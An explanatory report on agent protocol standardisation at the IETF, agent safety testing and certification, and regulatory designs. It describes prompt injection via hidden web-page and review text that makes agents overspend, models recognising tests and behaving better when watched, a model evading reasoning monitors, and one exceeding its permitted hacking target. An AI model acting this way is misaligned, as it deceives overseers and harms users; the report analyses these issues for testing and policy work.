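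Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) concerns an earlier step, in which an application finds out what agents and tools exist. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, asks how companies should think about ARD alongside MCP and A2A. Other discovery methods already existed, including the MCP project's registry of servers and the "card" that an A2A agent can publish to describe what it does. The IETF has also started work on discovery.

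RIPE Labs' *birds of a feather at ietf 126 vienna* describes a rush of competing protocols, including two more, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, the identity consultant Flanagan (2026) reports that two independent proposals for authorisation are both named AAuth. Dick Hardt's AAuth is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, calls the situation a land grab, although he heads two companies in the field and so has a stake in it himself.

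Some of this overlap will be resolved without a standards body. In 2025, for example, the team behind the Agent Communication Protocol, which came from IBM, merged its work into A2A. Many of the other efforts address related but different problems. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, compared AI projects at the two organisations and found less direct duplication than she thought people would expect. For example, one IETF group lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content, while another lets automated visitors prove their identity to websites.

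### The IETF's route to the July meeting

The IETF took up agents a year after MCP was released. Participants at a side meeting in November 2025 raised questions about how agents find each other, how users control permissions and how to keep people in the loop. According to the IETF blog post about the meeting, there was little need to standardise how people communicate with their own agents, since each company would want to do this in its own way.

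A session in Shenzhen on 18 March 2026, which was not intended to form a working group, brought the various efforts together. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, the aims were to summarise work inside and outside the IETF and identify what the IETF could usefully take on. Slides from the session (IETF, 2026) link to at least eight drafts, three of which concern running agent protocols over the same new transport protocol, Media over QUIC (MoQ).

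The agentproto BoF, on agent communication, followed in Vienna on 23 July. The IETF counted 368 attendees. By then the draft charter included communication between people and agents. All the presenters worked for Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Alibaba or Cisco, and none worked for the companies that had started MCP and A2A.

At the end, the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The answers guide the chairs and the steering group but don't bind them, and consensus has to be confirmed on the mailing list.

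| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form, based on this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
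| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

About three-quarters of those with an opinion wanted a working group, but a similar share thought its scope was wrong. If the same 210 or so people answered both questions, at least 68 held both views. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, warned against reading "not correct" as "not complete", so some may have wanted a longer list of tasks. But most of the recorded comments on scope asked for a smaller or clearer one.

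The last two rows matter more for an organisation that values running code. For every person willing to implement the protocols, more than three were willing to write or review documents about them. The chairs added the question about implementation at the session, and fewer people answered it. Some may also have been unable to commit their employers to the work. Even so, 42 potential implementers would be plenty if they worked on the products that people use, but the poll had no question about where they worked.

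### Sessions, context and frameworks

The proponents wanted the working group to produce a session protocol and a framework. They explained the session protocol with the example of a business traveller whose agent has booked a flight and a hotel, and who then says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". This message has to reach the agent responsible for the hotel, perhaps through agents at several other companies, and interrupt whatever that agent is doing. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, treats each request separately. WebSocket, which keeps a connection open, cannot put an urgent message ahead of a large file. The proponents therefore proposed a new layer beneath MCP and A2A in which agents could start, change and end a session that carried speech, text and files together.

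A backup slide in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a traveller who had planned to visit three cities and decides on two. The agents further down the chain must work out which flights and hotels belong to the dropped city, whether anyone has paid for them and whether refunds are due. To do this they need the context of the task, which the proponents argued gets lost between MCP, A2A and similar projects because each manages context in its own way. Suhas Nandakumar supported them as an implementer who has to write custom code to join dozens of agent systems.

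Richard Barnes suspected that this was a problem for applications rather than protocols, and noted that none of the internet's best-known protocols lets users pause and resume. Mark Nottingham asked why building this into a protocol would be better than leaving it to the programs at each end. Santosh Pallagatti wondered why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handled sessions and context at scale, would rebuild their software on a new IETF layer.

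That question became more pressing because MCP's maintainers planned to remove sessions five days later. But Rosenberg, who supported the work, thought the difficulty of combining sessions with large services in MCP showed the need for a new protocol that could support both.

This disagreement loosely resembles the 1970s dispute over virtual circuits and datagrams. Equipment makers and a phone company were again among those who wanted lasting connections, while the software project had chosen not to use them. The parallel is only loose because the new sessions would belong to the agents, not the network that carries their messages.

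Ted Hardie suggested that the real task was to pass context along as work moved between agents, companies and kinds of media. A session usually joins two parties for a limited time, whereas context has to follow the task. Described this way, the protocol would no longer look like a replacement for MCP or A2A. Rosenberg liked the idea. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has a context ID, which agents with a common objective share. Brian Trammell replied that the IETF could define what such an ID means, for A2A and others to use. That would be a much smaller job than defining a whole session protocol, and he urged the group to look for the minimum set of building blocks.

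The framework document would show how sessions, identity, permissions and discovery fit together. Hardie wanted to write it first, so that everyone understood the parts. Stephen Farrell thought it might be best to drop it, and Eliot Lear warned that the IETF had previously published a framework that arguably nobody ever used.

Farrell also had the most serious doubt about safety. Each agent in a chain may add its own permissions, which complicates the information passed along, and nobody had built a proof of concept to show that agents could handle it safely. He suggested waiting until others had done so and then filling any gaps. This is the traditional IETF approach, and it would have avoided a standard for something that doesn't work. But the companies building the proof of concept will make the main decisions, and others will depend on their product before anyone reviews it. This happened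 with SPDY, whose compression flaw the IETF corrected only after Google had deployed the protocol.

Weiqiang Cheng wanted the IETF to form working groups soon so that it could keep pace with outside communities. But Grace Rachmany thought the apparent fragmentation might just be early experimentation, and asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. The minutes record no answer, but replacing a published framework would take a new RFC.

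### Where the IETF efforts stand

| Effort | Question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DAWN | How does a client find an agent? | Active working group since October 2026 |
| WIMSE | Which piece of software is this? | Existing working group, with a draft on agents |
| OAuth | What may it do, and for whom? | Existing working group, still discussing proposals for agents |
| agentproto | How do agents keep a shared task together? | BoF in July 2026, charter sent back for revision |
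| AUDIT | Who did what, on whose authority? | BoF in November 2026 |

DAWN moved fastest. Its July BoF found enough support to continue, and APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) forecast a formal proposal at the next meeting, in November. The steering group acted before then. The group's charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), is marked "Approved" and was last updated on 22 October, and the working group is active.

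Review tightened the charter before it was approved. An August draft said only that the group would "consider" protecting the information that agents exchange. Roman Danyliw, a member of the steering group, blocked the draft and asked whether that meant the group could ignore security, according to the IETF ballot. He also asked what the "minimum discovery information" was, since the draft gave only possible examples. The approved charter requires protection against tampering and specifies the kind of information, such as an agent's type, address and communication protocol. It no longer mentions confidentiality, which matters less now that the information is limited to public properties.

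DAWN aims only to let a client find all the agents in a shop, all those an employer makes available to its staff, or all those of a particular company. For now, it excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents and judging whether to trust them. This is the kind of small, separable task that agentproto's critics wanted. But if DAWN adopted a draft immediately and then took 31 months, the average time after adoption in the 2018 sample of RFCs, its protocol would appear in about May 2029. At its average pace, MCP would have had six more versions by then.

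WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is an older working group on how programs prove their identity to each other. Charles Eckel of the steering group noted in the DAWN ballot that WIMSE was adopting a draft on agent identity and authorisation in August. Flanagan's December guide lists a WIMSE draft called the AI Identity Management System, whose file name follows the IETF's format for drafts that a working group has adopted.

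The OAuth working group held online meetings in September and planned more for October. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) says the group is reconsidering old assumptions, including those about how directly a person is involved when software asks for access. The proposals under discussion vary in maturity, and the group has not necessarily accepted them.

Agentproto's status is less clear. Before the July meeting, its IETF page said "Not chartered yet", and the meeting ended with plans for a new mailing list and a revised charter. A member of the MCP project had already suggested a change to the charter text, according to Dapeng Liu of Alibaba. DAWN's October charter lists agentproto among the groups it will coordinate with, but that doesn't show that the steering group has approved agentproto.

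Kühlewind (2026) requested a meeting on *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, and the IETF's leaders declined about six weeks later, on 6 July. A second request succeeded, and the birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session took place in San Francisco in November. Its agenda has examples from consumers and corporate cloud services, half an hour on scope and a proposed charter.

The IETF meets about every four months, and agentproto used one meeting each for a side meeting, a coordination session and a BoF. At METR's doubling time, the length of tasks agents can complete doubled from one step to the next. DAWN was approved between meetings, which shows that a proposal doesn't have to follow this timetable when the participants agree on a small task.

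### Connection, identity, permission and records

All these efforts concern an agent's exchanges with the outside world. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip and exceeds its user's budget. It might do so because a hotel's web page contains hidden instructions for agents to choose the most expensive suite. DAWN's protocol could help the agent find the hotel's booking service. A WIMSE credential could prove which software was calling, an OAuth token could show that the user had allowed it to book, and A2A or MCP could carry the request. These protocols and credentials could all work as designed without stopping the agent from booking the suite.

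A permission can prevent some of this if it includes a limit that a machine can check. If a token allowed payments of up to €200, a booking service could refuse anything higher. It couldn't check whether the user would have liked the hotel, or whether the agent chose it for the right reasons. The protocols leave setting the limit to the user, the employer or the company that makes the agent.

The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from May, proposes records from which an investigator could later reconstruct the whole chain from the user's intention to the final action, including each agent that passed the task on. These records could show who should pay for the suite. But Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out at the July BoF that sessions end and credentials expire, so a record is useful only if it leads to somebody who remains responsible for the agent.

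Better records also put users' privacy at risk. Flanagan compares knowing that somebody visited several airline websites with knowing their instructions to an agent, which might ask for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If companies link such records, they will learn far more than any of them needs to complete a booking. A service can often check that an agent has permission without knowing who gave it, and Flanagan warns against collecting identities by default.

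The draft charter for agentproto excludes the agent's own conduct, including decision-making, planning and "AI agent behavioral security", with preventing the model from hallucinating as the example. The one exception is that the group may limit the damage from such errors through a protocol for asking the user to confirm an action. It could therefore specify how an agent's question reaches the user and how the answer comes back, but the agent's maker would still decide when the agent has to ask. Altanai Bisht objected to the blanket exclusion and wanted the protocol at least to carry signals that would help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls.

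The exclusion is sensible for an organisation of network engineers, who can define a message precisely but have no agreed way to specify good judgment. It also avoids a subject the group's members might argue about for years. DAWN has likewise left evaluating trust to others, and MCP's maintainers can only recommend that applications ask for consent. A company could implement all of these protocols correctly and still release an agent that spends its users' money carelessly.

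## Tests and certificates for agent behaviour

A programmer who implements MCP incorrectly usually finds out within minutes, because the program at the other end rejects the message, but the maker of an agent that spends money carelessly may not find out for months. Running code helped protocols by exposing mistakes early. It can do the same for safety only if an agent's bad behaviour is as easy to notice as a rejected message.

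### Why a working agent proves little

Even one successful test is good evidence that a program follows a message format. A program that can send one correct booking request can almost certainly send a thousand, since they all have the same form.

An unsafe agent can also make a thousand bookings without trouble. If it pays without its user's permission once in every 10,000 purchases, perhaps when a web page has unusual wording, demonstrations and nearly all sales still go well. A customer who loses money may assume the mistake was their own, and the agent's maker has no loss of its own to investigate.

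A tester can look for the failure deliberately, but rare failures take a lot of looking. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester therefore needs about

*n* = 3/*p*

trials, which is 30,000 for a failure rate of one in 10,000. A tester who stopped after 1,000 would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the agent's users made a million purchases a day, about 100 of them would be unauthorised.

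Even 30,000 clean trials are good evidence of how an agent will handle real purchases only if the test purchases resemble real ones and the agent behaves the same way in both. Browser tests meet these conditions easily, because a checkbox in Web Platform Tests is an ordinary checkbox, but both conditions are in doubt for tests of agents.

### Inspect and the joint exercises

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released free test software named Inspect in 2024. An Inspect test consists of a set of scenarios, an agent with its tools, and a scorer, which is a program or another AI model that marks the result. To test a rule about payments, a tester could give the agent a simulated bank account and have the scorer check whether any money left the account before the simulated user agreed. Another institute can run the same test files on a different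 agent.

Governments have also piloted tests together, through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of a single model. The second exercise covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

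The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led those on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The United States helped lead the first exercise, but UK AISI does not list it among the participants in the third.

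The participants tested a mix of open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so the exercise is poor evidence of how safe any particular agent was. Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise* lists a common approach to multilingual safety testing as one aim. The second exercise came less than three months after the first, and the third about five months after that. This pace is similar to MCP's, but the exercises produced advice on methods and set no pass mark, and no company has to take part.

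Testers who run the same scenarios can still get different results, partly by chance. Suppose an agent leaks private data in 10% of cases, and two institutes each run 50 trials. Anything from 2 to 9 leaks would be unremarkable, so one institute could report a rate of 4% and the other 18% without either making a mistake.

The software around a model can affect its test score more than chance does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles released in March 2026. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the benchmark's default set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which let the model reuse its earlier reasoning. The default set-up also cost more to run, at $26,000 compared with $19,000. If safety testers use weaker software than customers do, they may clear an agent that can do more in practice than it did in the test.

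Scoring can also mislead. An agent that can't use an email program won't leak a customer's address through it, so a scorer that checks only for leaks will pass the agent. The next model may be able to use the program and leak the address. To tell a careful agent from an incompetent one, testers have to read what the agent tried to do, which takes much longer than counting passes.

Inspect can remove accidental differences between testers, as shared tests did for browser makers. It can't show whether the testers chose the right scenarios or whether one leak in a hundred is acceptable.

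### OWASP's list and AIUC-1

Private groups have produced documents specifically about agents faster than the formal committees have. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, published a list of the ten biggest risks for agents. They include attackers redirecting an agent's goals and agents misusing their tools. OWASP says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. OWASP (2025) quotes a researcher who praises the list's "remarkably quick turnaround". The researcher works for Astrix, which counted passwords on MCP servers and sells protection against such risks.

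The list has 2026 in its title, but even if a new edition came out every year, the length of tasks agents can complete would grow eightfold between editions at METR's four-month doubling time. OWASP's similar list for language models took 15 months to get from its first edition, in August 2023, to its next full edition, in November 2024. The agent list will probably go out of date more slowly than this suggests, because misusing a tool is a risk at any task length. But it has no pass mark either, so nobody can disprove a company's claim to follow it.

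AIUC-1 is a private standard for agents that companies can pass or fail, and those that pass receive a certificate. According to Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, it contains more than 50 safeguards in six areas, and a certified company must renew its certificate every year and have an outsider test its agent every quarter. The standard changes quickly. CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* reports that the update of 15 April 2026 revised or added 14 requirements and 23 of the more detailed controls.

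The yearly certificate is slower to change than the rest of the scheme. A company that passes its audit the day before an update can show customers the same certificate for almost 12 months. The quarterly tests therefore matter more, because their results are never much more than three months old, though they may no longer apply if the company replaces the model behind its agent between tests.

Nearly everyone who explains AIUC-1 has a stake in it. Resilient Cyber's account comes from someone who had recently joined the consortium behind the standard, whose members include Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle. Sigman (2026) wrote *What is AIUC-1?* for Schellman, which audits companies against the standard. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) advertises compliance software for it and mentions that companies can combine certification with AI insurance. arc42's *AIUC-1*, a page on a software-quality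 site, warns that a single small company drives the initiative. None of these sources gives figures on whether certified agents cause less harm than uncertified ones, which a customer would need to know.

### Tests that stop being hard

A model solved nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 about six months after they came out. An ISO project that began on the day of their release would probably still be on its working draft. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists scores of 98% on the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. Researchers call such tests saturated, because they can no longer show whether the next model is better.

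Safety tests also saturate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, reports that OpenAI has dropped two older tests of prompt injection because recent models pass them too easily. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document. On a newer test, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

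A model that gets a near-perfect score on a safety test may have become generally harder to fool, or it may have learned to resist the kinds of attack in the test. To help distinguish the two, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its jailbreak tests from an automated attacker that it did not use in training. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. A high score on these tests is better evidence of general resistance, although OpenAI built both attackers.

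Small failure rates also add up. If an agent met 100 attacks, each with the 0.21% chance of success that remains, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19%

This assumes that the attacks are independent and no better than those in the test. Real attackers can improve theirs, so the true figure could be higher.

A standard could require a score of 99%, for example, but that number would lose its meaning as the test changed. OpenAI warns readers generally not to compare scores from different system cards, because its policies, test questions and scoring methods change. Nineteen days after publishing one card, it noted updates to some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions.

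### Agents that recognise a test

The other condition, that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, has become harder to rely on. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and that this could affect how safely it behaved.

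The problem has grown since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists among its main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to Forkast, the testing company Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length.

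A simple calculation shows why this is worse than having too few trials. Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share *m* of real situations, recognises a share *a* of tests, and always behaves well in those. The test then measures

(1 − *a*) × *m*

If *m* is 10% and *a* is 41.1%, testers will measure 5.9%. Running ten times as many trials makes that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. If the agent recognises every test, testers will measure zero, whatever it does elsewhere.

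This is a worst case, because a model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would. But researchers may also undercount recognition, since they can count only the signs they see, and Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests without showing it in its reasoning. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

One of OpenAI's results shows how hard it is to interpret a test that a model never fails. OpenAI gave models very difficult or impossible hacking exercises to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in public use, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it in at least half of the runs. Astra may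 be better behaved, but the test can't settle this. A week after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Monitoring agents in real use avoids part of the difficulty, since the purchases are real. OpenAI monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does with tools for customers, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. This is the closest equivalent so far to the rejected message that a programmer gets when something is wrong. But OpenAI decides what counts as a warning sign and which results to publish, and customers bear any harm done before someone reacts. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning, so the monitoring needs testing too.

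### A safety document and a safety lead

None of this shows whether written safety rules change what agents do. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026). They compared single agents with teams running on the same model, and then changed how the teams worked.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 people, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half the cases. Meeting the 95% goal meant catching 27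 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between saving patients and staying within budget.

Each team had a project manager, which divided up the work, and eight programmers, each with its own part. With the most capable model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught a smaller share of cases than single agents did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

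Srinivasan and colleagues then tried a group chat, several forms of mutual review, and different ways of assigning responsibility. In one version, the manager first wrote safety requirements for the whole system and gave them to everyone. In another, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change anybody's work. The researchers ran each version about 30 times per model and had another AI model read the agents' records to see whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed patients coming to harm and tried to fix it.

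| Set-up | Gain in cases caught over an ordinary team | Share of gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 62% |

Ordinary teams did badly mainly because each agent kept to its own part. When nobody was responsible for the whole program, the agents tested it less often, and those that noticed harm were less likely to act on it. A safety lead largely corrected this. The document helped in another way, apparently by making every agent more cautious in its own work. Mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

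A second task, a program for recommending news articles, gave a similar ranking but weaker evidence for the explanation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Combining the document and the lead brought all but one model within a few points of the single agent. In a third set of tasks, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead improved the ethical quality of Claude Opus 4.1's proposals, as judged by another Claude model.

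The result on the safety lead is encouraging for standards because the rule is short and doesn't depend on how capable the agents are. Requiring somebody to be responsible for the whole system also resembles what ISO/IEC 42001 already requires of human organisations. The differences between tasks are less encouraging, because a company can't assume that a model which passed its tests alone will behave as well in a team. A certificate for a single agent therefore shouldn't cover a team.

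The experiment doesn't show that an ISO standard or an industry code would have the same effect as the document. The team's own manager wrote it for one project, and an agent might make less use of a general 60-page document written by a committee. Anthropic made all the models and employs some of the researchers. In the sepsis task, "safer" also meant more cautious. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score, at $4,000 per patient, and a hospital might prefer a balance between safety and cost.

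### What earlier certificates were worth

A certificate is supposed to spare customers from checking an agent's behaviour themselves. Whether it succeeds depends on who applies for one and how carefully the certifier checks. Earlier technologies provide good evidence on both.

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal among about 529,000 popular sites. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor. That firm's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs the site offered to check them for spyware.

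| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it, so a customer who knew nothing else about the sites would have done better to avoid those that had it. A seal helps customers identify trustworthy sites only if good sites hold it more often than bad ones. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

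Edelman explains this by adverse selection. Dubious sites gain most from looking respectable, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. It also charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. However, he had to judge the older members by their later behaviour.

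TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every site had to make changes before it got the seal. Both accounts can be true, since a dubious site may improve enough to pass and still be worse than average. SiteAdvisor also looked for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that these were what users cared about. A buyer could misread an agent's certificate in the same way, by taking proof of good record-keeping as a promise that the agent won't waste money.

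TRUSTe's competitor BBBOnLine examined its applicants more thoroughly and had better results. Three of 287 sites with its certificate were found to be untrustworthy, but a random group of that size would have included about seven, so the difference could be luck. BBBOnLine's checks were also slow, and it built up a backlog. It issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. TRUSTe certified far more sites with its lighter checks, but customers could learn less from its certificates.

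Edelman compared certified sites with others, but his study couldn't show what a certifier had overlooked at a particular site. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested that directly. Shops that take cards online must follow the payment-card industry's security standard, and a scanning company checks their websites every quarter. The researchers built an imitation online shop with 35 known security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They then paid six scanning services, at prices from $250 to $2,995 a year, to certify it.

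All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. Some did so after detecting a flaw that should have meant automatic failure. The services that the industry had officially approved all missed three well-known types of attack on websites. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the available tools were also weak, and four general-purpose scanners missed most of the same flaws.

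Rahaman and colleagues then scanned 1,203 real online shops with their own software. Of these, 94% had at least one violation of the standard, and 86% had violations serious enough to disqualify them. These figures measure how well shops followed the standard, not how often a given certifier was wrong. The study also left out on-site audits, in which an assessor inspects the systems and interviews staff. Such audits may work better, but most shops were too small to need one. Target, the American retailer, was officially compliant but still lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

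In both cases the certifier took money from the companies it judged and lost little when it made mistakes. TRUSTe even told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates. Insurance could improve on this for AIUC-1, because an insurer that covers a badly tested agent has to pay for the damage. The insurer would have less reason to care about harm that the policy excludes or that victims never trace back to the agent.

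A cheaper way to check certifiers, modelled on the imitation shop, could be to give auditors an agent with known faults, such as one that sometimes pays without asking, and publish which auditors certified it. Their mistakes would then be as visible as a program's mistake when it sends a malformed message.

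## Proposed designs for agent safety standards

A certificate for an agent loses its value when attackers find a method that its test doesn't cover. Someone then has to change the rule, and companies have to follow the new one. Lawmakers, academics and companies have proposed many ways to arrange this, and most are versions of five designs.

One example can illustrate all of these designs. Suppose a researcher finds that instructions hidden in hotel reviews make several popular agents pay for rooms their users never asked for. Existing filters miss the instructions, and criminals copy the trick within a week.

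### Lasting duties with technical annexes

A law can state a duty that should hold for decades, such as preventing agents from obeying strangers, and leave the tests to an annex that experts revise often. China regulates chatbots roughly this way. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes how the government issued general rules in 2023 and a standards committee added numerical requirements. Developers need at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. An annex on hidden instructions would also need both kinds of question, because an agent that ignores every web page can't be hijacked but also can't do useful tasks such as booking a hotel.

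In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to limit catastrophic risks from the most capable models. The bill would require large developers to write and follow a safety framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026).

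For the hotel reviews, experts would add the trick to the annex's tests and leave the duty unchanged. How the law refers to the annex would determine when companies had to pass the new tests. *References to standards in regulations*, from Croatia's standards institute (HZN), defines a dated reference as one that doesn't cover later revisions unless the regulation itself changes. An undated reference always means the latest version.

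Dated references can tie a rule to old texts for a long time. Glass for Europe, a trade association, gives the example of a 2005 European standard for laminated glass that cites the 1998 versions of six other texts. New versions of all six came out in 2011, but no authority or customer could demand tests under them until somebody revised the 2005 standard and the EU cited the revision. If a law on agents used dated references in this way, the latest test set could include the hidden reviews for years before any company had to use it.

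An undated reference avoids the wait but lets whoever edits the document change the law. If a statute required agents to follow the current version of MCP, the project's maintainers could add or remove legal duties without a legislative vote. Some of those maintainers work for companies the statute would regulate. US federal regulations can incorporate only the edition the agency has approved, so the Justice Department could not have made future versions of W3C's accessibility guidelines binding. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC, 2018) tells regulators to check what their jurisdiction allows.

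Lawmakers can also impose a general duty to follow the "state of the art" instead of naming a specific document. The IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia, mentions such duties in its entry *reference to standards* (2013), and the EU's Code of Practice has a similar requirement for evaluations. In *Standards for Agentic Systems*, jedilawyer and Valz warned that such a duty in a California bill on watermarks for AI-generated content could make compliance "a constantly moving target".

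The best answer to the objection about delegated power is to have a public agency adopt each new annex after a short notice period, so that somebody accountable approves every change. The agency would need staff who understand the attacks. A forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, argues that the bill does too little to provide them.

### Provisional standards that expire

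A standards body could adopt a rule for a limited time, and only after two teams had implemented it independently and outsiders had tried to break it. No single group advocates this whole design, but its parts have precedents. The IETF requires two implementations for its highest status, NIST's competitions invited attacks before adoption, and web certificates expire. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional government order to suspend a model would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary of Commerce could renew it only by showing again that the danger was imminent.

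To guard against the hidden reviews, someone might propose a rule that an agent must ask its user before paying if it has read text from strangers during the task. Two companies would build this, and testers would have a month to attack it, with a prize for each successful attack. If drafting and testing took four months, adoption took two and the rule lasted 12, its average age while in force would be 4 + 2 + 12/2 = 12 months, compared with 78 for the slow committee standard.

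The two implementations would have to run on different models. Agents from rival companies often use the same model, and a sentence that fools it may fool both agents.

Criminals would be using the trick during those four months, so this design also needs an emergency measure. A more lasting objection is that the rule may expire before its replacement is ready, so companies that prefer no rule would gain by delaying the replacement. The body could give them a reason to finish it by making the fallback stricter than the rule, for example by requiring confirmation of every payment.

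### Rules from firms that control access

Browser makers shortened the life of web certificates by refusing to accept longer ones. Model providers, cloud companies, app stores, payment networks and insurers could put similar pressure on agent developers. A model provider could add a filter for the hidden reviews within days, and every agent that used its model would get it without a ballot. An app store could remove agents that remained vulnerable to the trick. An insurer would usually have to wait for a policy to come up for renewal, which could take a year.

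jedilawyer and Valz recommend insurance for agents' transactions, including policies that pay automatically when an agent malfunctions. Such insurance is harder to offer than it sounds, because many agents share a model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year in total. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $2 million. If all the companies use one model and a single trick works on all of them at once, there is instead a 1% chance of paying $100 million. The insurer would have to hold far more money in reserve, limit how many customers could use the same model, or exclude such attacks.

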